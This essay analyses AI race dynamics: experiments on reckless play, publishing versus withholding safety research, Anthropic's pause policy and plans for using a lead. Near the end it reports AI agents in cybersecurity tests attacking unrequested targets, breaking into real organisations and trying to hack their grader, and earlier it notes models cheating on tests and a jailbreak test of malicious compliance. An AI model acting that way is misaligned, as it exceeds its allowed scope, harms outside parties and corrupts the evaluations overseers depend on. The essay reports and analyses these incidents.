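Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and people's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If a player's rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 70%.

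The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In one version of the analysis, after both players had chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57% (p = 0.048). The result wasn't statistically significant when they left the player's first move out of the model, and simpler versions showed a slight effect in the opposite direction, possibly because choosing Unsafe tends to put players ahead.

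Even the imitation effect shrinks and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. No group played without a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people reckless. Unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them, whereas a real catastrophe would hurt everyone.

The experiment suggests that B will respond more to seeing A cut corners than to being behind. This would be good news for a careful developer with a private gain, but the participants were volunteers in a short online game, and executives with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently.

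### What companies have done

The best-known case of a rival's reaction is Google's response to ChatGPT. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. The company also had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had kept it from general release, partly out of concern for the company's reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it.

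Google learned from OpenAI's product that people wanted a chatbot and that a competitor might win them over. It didn't need OpenAI's methods to build its own. The case is therefore good evidence that a product alone can speed up a rival's release. It is weaker evidence about safety, because nobody knows when Google would otherwise have launched Bard or how much more testing it would have done. Bard's failures were also mostly embarrassing mistakes, far less serious than the harms that the race models cover.

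In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article describes American companies as racing to get new models to market.

It also describes other pressures on testing. Larger tests use more computing power, which is expensive. Testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't finish a thorough evaluation in time. Models increasingly recognise tests and cheat on them. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said that building a harder cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. These pressures would make even an unchanged testing period feel too short.

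The testers' accounts are worrying, but they leave out which releases a company hurried and which rival it was responding to. They also predate the autumn's embedded evaluations. To test the causal claim, one could compare how long the same company gave testers before ordinary releases and before releases that came just after a competitor's surprise launch. Companies would have to publish the dates testers received access, which would be worth knowing in any case.

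### Can safety research help reckless developers?

In 2026, some people who care about AI safety concluded from race dynamics that, without regulation, new safety research makes the world more dangerous. They argue that because developers can choose whether to adopt the safeguards it recommends, careful ones adopt them and slow down while reckless ones ignore them. More capable developers attract more investment and can use better models in their own research, so an early advantage grows and a reckless developer eventually leads.

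Suppose that without the new research, A would grow from 100 to 150 points of capability and B from 80 to 120, with both keeping their present ratios. Because of the research, A adopts demanding safeguards and reaches only 115 points of capability, but has 92 of safety, a ratio of 0.80. B ignores the research and still reaches 120 points of capability with 30 of safety. B is now the most capable developer, so the ratio at the frontier is 0.25 instead of 0.60. Yet the pooled ratio is 0.519 (122/235) instead of 0.444, and the lowest ratio is still 0.25. The argument works if the main danger comes from whoever leads, but it is much less convincing for other harms.

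The argument also depends on safeguards being expensive enough to change who leads, and there is little sign of this so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index and also make some of the most capable models. DeepSeek and Mistral scored far worse and have less capable models. Safeguards may still be expensive, since rich companies can afford both safety and capability, and the cost may rise as safeguards become more demanding. But anyone who expects careful developers to fall behind should explain why they have not.

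The argument also assumes that all safety research adds to a developer's burdens. Some research shows that a new precaution is necessary, which slows down whoever takes it seriously. Other research finds a less burdensome way to provide protection that careful developers already provide. If A replaces slow human review with an automated monitor that works equally well, A speeds up and B gains nothing it wanted. The argument is a decent reason to prefer the second kind of research and to work on common rules as well, but it doesn't justify giving up on safety research.

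### When a private gain calms the race

A private gain that increases A's lead may have benefits that offset B's reaction. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader becomes safer as its advantage grows, because the second team would have to take a bigger risk to catch up. A real leader, however, might not use its lead to improve safety.

A large lead might also discourage the followers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, once the leader's advantage is at least as large as the enmity between the teams, the second team has nothing to gain by cutting corners, and the leader can take every precaution. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower moves at full speed until it catches up, even when the leader holds back, because its profits grow as it improves and only the most capable firm creates risk. Recent history looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since developers of open-weight models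 have trailed the leaders for years and keep releasing new ones.

In the most hopeful case, customers prefer the safer product. If A's private advance makes its model noticeably more reliable as well as more capable, B may have to improve its own safety to win those customers back. If B responds by adding 3 points of safety along with 5 of capability, the pooled ratio rises to 0.461 (89/193), which is higher than if B had not reacted. This works only for kinds of safety that customers can see, such as whether a model deletes their files, and not for those they can't, such as whether it would help a stranger build a weapon.

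## Should a safety-minded developer publish its research?

A developer that worries about its rivals' safety has a reason to publish what it learns about safety and keep quiet about what makes models more capable. But many findings improve both safety and capability. Findings can reach rivals in several ways, and publication is the one a developer controls most directly.

When developer A decides whether to publish, it has already gained what it can from the research. The decision therefore depends on how much developer B would learn from the publication that it would not have learned anyway. Research can be worth doing even when it is not worth publishing.

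### Applying the spillover condition

Suppose A has gained its 6 points of safety and 8 of capability, and B will pick up 3 of the capability points even if A publishes nothing. The pooled ratio is then 0.450 (86/191). If A publishes its training methods and B gets 6 points instead of 3, the ratio falls to 0.443 (86/194). Publishing a pure capability finding increases capability spillover but not safety spillover, so if everyone otherwise behaves as before, it can only lower the pooled ratio.

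If A publishes only its safety findings and B puts 3 of the 6 points into practice, the pooled ratio rises to 0.466 (89/191). If B ignores them, the ratio stays at 0.450, so A has little to lose by trying. Publishing tests can be riskier. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) warn that developers might train their models against published tests for deception. The models could then pass and still deceive people in ways nobody had thought to test for, so Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some tests in reserve.

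Findings that improve both safety and capability are harder to judge. In the original two-developer example, suppose A invents a tool for seeing what a model is computing, worth 6 points of safety and 4 of capability. The pooled ratio rises from 0.444 to 0.467 (86/184) before A publishes anything. If A publishes, B will use the tool to improve its training and gain all 4 points of capability. Publishing then raises the pooled ratio only if B's gain has a ratio above 0.467, so B has to adopt more than about 1.9 of the 6 points of safety. If B adopts 3 points, the pooled ratio rises to 0.473 (89/188). If B adopts only 1, it falls to 0.463 (87/188), which is still higher than before A did the research.

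B needs to adopt less safety research if it would have made some of the capability progress alone. For example, if it would have found 2 of the 4 capability points without A's help, it needs to adopt only about 0.9 points of safety. The requirement also depends on the rule for combining developers. If B adopts 1.5 points of safety and all 4 of capability, the pooled ratio falls slightly, but B's own ratio rises from 0.250 to 0.256. In that case, someone who fears misuse of the least guarded system should want A to publish, while someone who cares about the pooled ratio should not.

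### The case for withholding

OpenAI published most of its research in 2018, but its charter that year said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, architecture, training data or training compute, citing competition as well as safety.

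Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before selling it. It remains secretive about its methods, even with its embedded evaluators. But Anthropic now sells some of the most capable models in the world, and rivals can learn from a model's outputs without reading a paper about it. Much of the capability spillover therefore occurs even when Anthropic withholds its research.

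Conjecture, a small AI company in London, published an internal policy on hazardous information in 2022. The policy classifies projects as secret, private or public. Only named individuals know about a secret project, while selected groups may know about a private one. The advantage is that staff decide who may know about a project before they have exciting results to share.

Caution makes sense because nobody can reliably take back a publication. Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm. A researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned very little about whether a major one would be safe.

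Secrecy does not last, though. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to separate secret science from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade". Von Neumann also thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related for anyone to advance only the useful ones. Clancy replies that a delay of several years could still be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. But secrecy would probably last less than half a decade against rivals who are only months behind.

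Withholding capability research also protects a company's revenue, so outsiders can't easily tell caution from trade secrecy. Publishing a safety method that also made a competitor's product more attractive would be more revealing, because the company would be giving up money for the sake of safety.

### What secrecy costs

If A keeps its new tool to itself, B's systems stay as dangerous as before, and outsiders can't check whether the tool works. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that researchers who expect to publish take more care to make their findings robust and explain them well, and that others can then correct or extend them. Publication helps newcomers most, because they aren't in the small circles where researchers share private drafts.

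Embedded evaluators can solve part of this problem by checking the tool from the inside, but their verdict doesn't give B the method.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend "differential publishing", choosing the audience according to the risk. A researcher can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about safety, put it on a public server for research papers, or submit it to a major conference. Hobbhahn and Chan would at first share work with high potential to advance capabilities only with trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely.

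This is sensible advice for a researcher who wants comments from colleagues. It helps the global ratio less, because the developers with the worst safety are unlikely to be in anyone's trusted circle. Leaving B out keeps both capability and safety spillover low.

### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly released their code and published their algorithms and ideas. This would have extended an existing practice, since Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work regularly at conferences. He examined how openness affects the speed of progress, the closeness of the race and the range of people who can work on safety.

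How openness affects the speed of AI progress depends largely on whether one developer or all of them become more open. A single developer that publishes more than is profitable probably speeds up progress, since others can build on its work. A general rule of openness might slow progress, because companies may invest less in research if they can't profit from keeping it to themselves. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom also thought that safety work would gain less than other work from extra openness, because it was likely to be fairly open anyway. He considered all this a weak effect, since a little more openness would hardly change the speed of progress.

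He worried more about how close the race would be. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the developers. Suppose making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful developer overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

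Openness also lets outsiders work on both safety and capability, and Bostrom gives two reasons why safety might benefit more. First, people can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability, so outside critics are especially useful for safety. Second, outsiders have less money at stake. He notes that the second reason could work in reverse for an exceptionally safety-minded group, whose outside helpers might be less conscientious than its own staff.

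Bostrom's conclusions about openness depend on what is shared. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. Openness about what systems can do helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He thinks sharing science and code early does little harm if they would have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous, so a developer could publish at first and stop later. But a developer who can stop sharing whenever it likes can't reassure anyone that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

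That "early" period is probably over, at least for cyber capabilities. But secrecy may not do much to preserve a lead. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep their training methods private, yet their best models from early 2026 were almost equally capable. The race might be even closer if they published everything, but withholding papers has not given any of them a comfortable lead.

Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, a benefit that a safety-to-capability ratio cannot measure. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) calls the fear of such a monopoly justified. Even a careful developer with excellent safeguards could acquire more power than any company should have.

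### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the internal parts of a neural network to work out how it produces its answers. They hope to detect deception that ordinary tests would miss. But understanding how a network works may also help people build a better one.

According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly because safety researchers worried that H3, a new language-model design, was a capability advance that had come out of interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan report that two recent capability papers were motivated by Anthropic's work on induction heads, the parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. They knew of no other cases in which studying a particular network had clearly led to a capability gain. They say most advances had come from broad insights and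 trial and error.

Another comment on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says that, as far as its writer knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, is much more positive. It says that studies of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on relevant earlier words, have led to numerous fundamental improvements. Much of the difference arises because the essay counts informal analysis as interpretability, including work that relies on intuition and experiment. The essay is decent evidence that understanding models helps people improve them, but weaker evidence that the more structured research safety teams usually publish does so.

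The main disagreement is about what will happen if interpretability research succeeds. Hobbhahn and Chan think better interpretability tools will probably help capability roughly in proportion to how much they help safety. If so, the field may have done no harm so far only because its tools were not yet good enough to be useful for anything. One contributor to their post, who gives only the name Lucius, thinks researchers need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expects anyone who understood them that well could also design far more capable systems. Stephen Casper, another contributor, points out that many techniques for making networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse. Such techniques are good candidates for publication because they add safety without adding capability.

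In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) guesses that interpretability research is not yet close to major capability insights and that secrecy would stunt the field's growth. But he expects researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they make AI safe, so he thinks they will have to keep their work private before then. He would like them to form a cross-organisation network in which they share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He says that keeping direct capability research private is much more important.

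In a reply to Soares, one writer argues that secrecy does more harm than Soares assumes. If interpretability depends on one great insight, a small group could find it in private, but if it depends on good software, the software will improve because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The writer would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models. That seems a good trade only if developers use the tools to check for danger as well as to fix bugs, which is the same condition B had to meet in the numerical example.

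Other replies to Hobbhahn and Chan make a simpler case for publishing. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so the same paper should speed up interpretability by a larger percentage. This is a strong argument for publishing ordinary results, such as another example of a mechanism researchers already understand. It is less convincing for a fundamental discovery, because the same imbalance means most of its readers would be looking for ways to improve capabilities.

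Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks the choice of project matters more than the choice to publish. He says that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. That is good advice for someone with many projects to choose from, but A's tool is a counterexample because it improved the pooled ratio even in the case where publishing it would have undone some of the improvement.

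The field kept publishing despite the dispute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) was written by Nanda and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and nonprofits.

### What developers publish and withhold

The leading American companies now publish a fair amount about their models' risks and very little about how they train them. Google was once unusually open, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position.

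Several Chinese companies have made almost the opposite choice. DeepSeek published R1's weights and the reinforcement learning algorithm behind it, and Z.ai and Moonshot also release their models' weights. Yet DeepSeek and Z.ai scored much lower than the American leaders on information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's index, which mainly covers disclosures about safety and risk. If other developers behave as before, this is the worse combination for the pooled ratio, because rivals gain capability but little safety.

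Nobody outside these companies knows how many safety findings they have chosen not to publish. A company's published papers might cover nearly all of its safety findings or only those with no commercial value.

### What if everyone published?

The arguments about copying mostly assume that publication changes what rivals know but not how hard anyone works. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* drops that assumption. It models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

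Suppose first that the companies keep their findings private, and one of them is deciding whether to accept another month of delay. Waiting postpones its profits and reduces its chance of winning the prize. It also makes a catastrophe less likely, but only by a third as much as if all three companies slowed down. Gan measures that benefit by how much a month of delay by everyone would reduce the cumulative hazard, meaning the hazard added up over the whole period. The company accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least:

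Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets N, the number of companies, to 3; r, the monthly discount rate, to 0.0025; π (pi), the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, to 0.5; and κ (kappa), how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, to 0.075. With these values, the company requires a reduction of about 0.083. Under a common rule that slowed all companies together, it would require only 0.0025, because no company would lose ground to another.

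Now suppose that every company publishes every capability finding at once:

1. All three companies work from the same frontier, so one company's discovery helps them all equally. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize however hard it works, and the reward for speed, κ(N − 1)π, disappears.
2. A company's extra research still adds only a third as much danger as extra research by all three. But it now also brings the company's own arrival forward by only a third as much, because the company is one of three contributors to a shared frontier. The two thirds cancel, so Nr becomes r.

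Each company therefore requires a reduction of just 0.0025, the same as under the common rule. The share of computing power spent on capability research falls from 50% to 0.06%. It would be 0.33% if the companies kept their findings private but the prize no longer depended on speed, so sharing findings reduces capability research even without a race. The dangerous period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, lasts 69 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and the model leaves out customer income, which might keep companies working.

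Gan gives three limits to the result:

- If companies publish late, each gets a head start for as long as the delay lasts, and part of the race returns. Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay would be a long one in this industry.
- If companies keep some research private, they can still get ahead, so they have a reason to speed up again.
- If companies publish openly, foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model leaves those rivals out, and sharing only within one country would require some way of keeping them from getting access.

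Unequal computing power is another difficulty. Gan's companies are identical, but a real company with far more chips could use a shared discovery sooner and still win. Bostrom had this situation in mind when he argued that openness would make the race closer without ending it. In his account, a developer can still pull ahead at the last moment by skipping safety work, whereas Gan's companies always finish together and never change how much they spend on safety.

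Gan's result is compatible with the worry about copying because the two concern different choices. If A alone publishes and everyone else behaves as before, B gains capability and the pooled ratio falls. If every company has to publish, each has less reason to do capability research, so there is less to copy. In the earlier example, the pooled ratio falls to 0.439 if B copies all 8 points of A's capability gain and none of its safety gain. If universal publication reduces A's capability gain from 8 points to 2, and B still copies all of it but none of A's 6 points of safety, the pooled ratio rises to 0.467 (86/184).

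A developer can't get this benefit if it is the only one publishing, because its rivals could use its findings while keeping their own private. It could offer to publish only if they did the same, but it would need to know that they were publishing everything. The company with the most valuable secret would gain the most by cheating.

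## When does a single developer's ratio matter most?

A developer can improve its own ratio without anyone's agreement, whereas a rule requiring every company to publish would depend on rivals who could gain by cheating. Anthropic's founders hoped that one careful company could do more than improve its own ratio. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls a plan to reduce the risk "not just for the models built by our company" but for everyone's.

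*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four kinds of useful work, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. It calls the idea highly controversial because readers who care about AI risk often assume that such projects do more harm than good.

Defenders of focusing on a single developer's ratio argue that whoever first builds decisive AI systems will determine what happens afterward. They also argue that a leading developer can use its lead to work on safety, that safety research needs the strongest models, and that a leader can set standards for other companies and for the law.

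### Getting there first

In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that a good outcome "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first", because the countries that build them will shape the rules. Its example is Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure. Anthropic instead gave Mythos to selected partners, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

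A stronger version of the claim involves a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. If AI could give one developer such a lead, the safety of that developer's AI when it gained the lead would matter more than the safety of anyone else's.

Either way, the winner has to end the danger from everyone else, or unsafe systems will soon exist alongside its safe one. It could strengthen the world's defences, persuade governments to impose a common rule, or force its rivals to stop. The Firefox repairs are a good example of strengthening defences, since they will still protect users after other developers catch up with Mythos. But protecting a population from an engineered virus is much harder than sending out a software update.

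Forcing rivals to stop would create dangers of its own. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whoever controlled a system capable of this could use it to seize power, and that a country expecting to lose the race might start a war to prevent that. A leader that seems certain to win could therefore make the period before its victory more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some AI risks could arise long after the first AGI, so building one safe system would not rule them out.

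Anthropic itself describes an ongoing contest and rejects the idea of a point at which one side has conclusively won. That is more realistic, but it weakens the claim, because being first in an ongoing contest mainly gives a developer more time.

### Spending a lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. A single leader can gain some of that time by slowing down, but only if its lead is long enough for the alignment work and it is willing to give up that lead.

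Suppose developer A has 60 points of safety and 100 of capability, and is six months ahead of developer B, which has 20 and 80. If A keeps advancing both for six months, it reaches 72 points of safety and 120 of capability, while B reaches 25 and 100. A's ratio is still 0.60, and the two developers' pooled ratio is 0.441 (97/220). If A instead holds its capability at 100 and moves staff and computing power to safety, it might reach 84 on safety. If B still reaches 25 and 100, A's ratio is then 0.84 and the pooled ratio is 0.545 (109/200).

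But B has now caught up, and a month later the most capable developer may have a ratio of about 0.25. A can use its lead this way only once. Much of the benefit may be temporary unless A's safety work also helps B, or A uses the six months to win support for a common rule.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by how much political will there is and how much time that will buys:

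| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries that cooperate closely | About 10 years | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | A fast, possibly "janky" handover of work to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Whatever the team can do with limited computing power |

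A single developer's ratio matters most under Plan C, where one company decides whether to use its lead for safety work. Under Plans A and B, governments secure the time for that work, and under Plan D, the company as a whole isn't interested in it.

A few months is too short to solve every safety problem, so Plan C ends in a handover. The company tries to make AI systems trustworthy enough to continue the safety work themselves. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses whether a company following this plan should pause as soon as it might not be able to control a smarter model, or continue until its models are good enough for the handover. The roadmap leans towards continuing, because accepting some risk of losing control earlier leaves more time to make the handover safe. A leader with a short lead might therefore have to make its own systems more dangerous for a while to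 reduce the total risk.

The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is America's lead over China, and no American company could use it to slow down alone. If Anthropic had stopped for a year in early 2026, OpenAI and Google, whose best models were about as capable, would have passed it long before any Chinese company did. Amodei therefore proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and speed limits, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. Such an agreement would be closer to Plan B than to Plan C.

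### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy of not training or releasing models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. According to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund's analysis for GovAI, the policy always had an exception. The original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover competitors with weaker safeguards.

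Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now lists some protections that it will maintain whatever its competitors do, and some stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, it will adopt the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The recommendations now include security that could stop a government from stealing model weights. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

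Anthropic gives a reason that bears directly on the choice between the local and global ratios. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

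The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude that a model had passed a danger threshold, because that conclusion could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. The new policy requires regular reports on the overall risk, in which the company can acknowledge a danger without having to pause.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company releases the model anyway would not have the same effect. They became more positive because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they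 thought honesty was better than a promise it wouldn't keep.

They are probably right about honesty, but the rewrite makes it harder to rely on a leading developer to use its lead for safety. Anthropic has to judge whether its own lead is clear, and concluding that it is would commit the company to expensive protections. That gives Anthropic a reason to conclude otherwise, which is much like the bad incentive it wanted to remove.

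Anthropic has made real but smaller sacrifices. It delayed selling the first Claude and restricted access to Mythos Preview, and Amodei says it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Delaying a model's sale is still much easier than not building the next one.

### Studying the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. It gives several grounds for this:

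- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer.
- Researchers need to know how a method's effects change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

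Anthropic also wanted staff who knew how to put new safety research into products quickly. It acknowledged that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

Anthropic feared that careful researchers would be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier". That is a strong reason to give safety researchers access to powerful models, but a weaker reason to lead the race. A company that trails by four months can study systems nearly as capable as the leader's, and METR's embedded evaluators can examine Anthropic's models even though METR doesn't build any.

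Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, researchers have plenty to do without stronger models, so a safety-focused company has less reason to build them than it did in 2023.

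Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the opposite possibility, that slowing capability progress would also slow safety progress, as one of the better arguments for racing. Alignment research may advance mainly because AI does, since stronger models give researchers better systems to study and may eventually do some of the research themselves.

In the earlier example, A's safety rose by 2 points a month while it raced and 4 points a month while it paused. If A ran out of useful things to study and gained only 1 point a month during the pause, it would end the pause with 66 points of safety. The pooled ratio would then be 0.455 (91/200), only slightly better than the 0.441 without a pause. If A gained less than about half a point a month, the pause would make the pooled ratio worse.

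### Leading by example

Amodei calls his plan for influencing other companies a "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses can help the public judge the industry. Anthropic also competes for staff, and Amodei says he asks recruits who chose it for a particular responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

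This can improve the global ratio only if rivals copy the practices and don't just hurry to match the products. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, complained that Anthropic hadn't explained why other developers would take any notice of its safety work. The recruitment story is a partial answer, though it comes from the chief executive of the company that benefits.

The safety policies are better evidence. Eleven other companies adopted one after Anthropic did, and Williams and Freund say the policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was more capable than Claude, so Anthropic evidently didn't need the best model to be influential.

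Amodei accepts that a company can encourage others when it is behind, but thinks it has more influence when it leads. He acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field." thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's practices are, in his view, woefully inadequate.

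A leader's example can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they hope others will imitate Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective protection if the cost is similar.

Influencing governments is harder. In 2023, Anthropic said that if AI safety proved essentially unsolvable, its role would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. Amodei's September 2026 essay was a milder alarm, with mixed results. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay's proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Anthropic and OpenAI soon let in embedded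 evaluators, but in November Amodei was still asking legislators for limits on speed.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom, but Karpf asks why the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the rules, though lawmakers can still use the evidence it provides. Amodei also wants legislation, including independent audits.

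### Is the careful developer actually safer?

All of this assumes that a developer that cares more about safety builds safer systems. Some developers do differ widely. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic chose the example to support its case for an American lead, but the test came from a government body and the gap is large.

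It is much less clear that Anthropic is safer than its closest competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Amodei says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work.

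Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The incidents dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. Amodei says that similar incidents, less severe than OpenAI's, have happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

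The incidents don't establish which company is safest, because a company that runs more tests will have more accidents, and one that searches its old records carefully will find more of them. To compare companies fairly, we would need to know how many tests each one ran, how difficult they were, and how thoroughly it looked for breaches. But the incidents do show that a strong commitment to safety doesn't reliably prevent basic failures such as connecting a test to the real internet. Suppose A's true safety score is 45 instead of 60. Its ratio is then 0.45, still well above B's 0.25, but a close competitor with 50 points of safety and the same capability as A would make a safer leader.

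Commercial pressure could narrow the difference further, because a developer that is careful today may become less careful after investors have bought its shares. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the industry to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Matuschak faults the 2023 essay for not discussing the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, all of which he expects to favour speed.

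### The case against racing

Supporters of racing often see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with two actors who each receive 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. Both therefore race, although each would have preferred that both hold back.

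Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs understate the danger of racing. An actor that is racing has less time for precautions, and society has less time to adapt. Besides misuse and war, they warn of AI systems escaping human control, of repeated disruptions that could cause social institutions to collapse, and of people gradually handing power to AI because competitors are doing so. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts one still has to consider the others.

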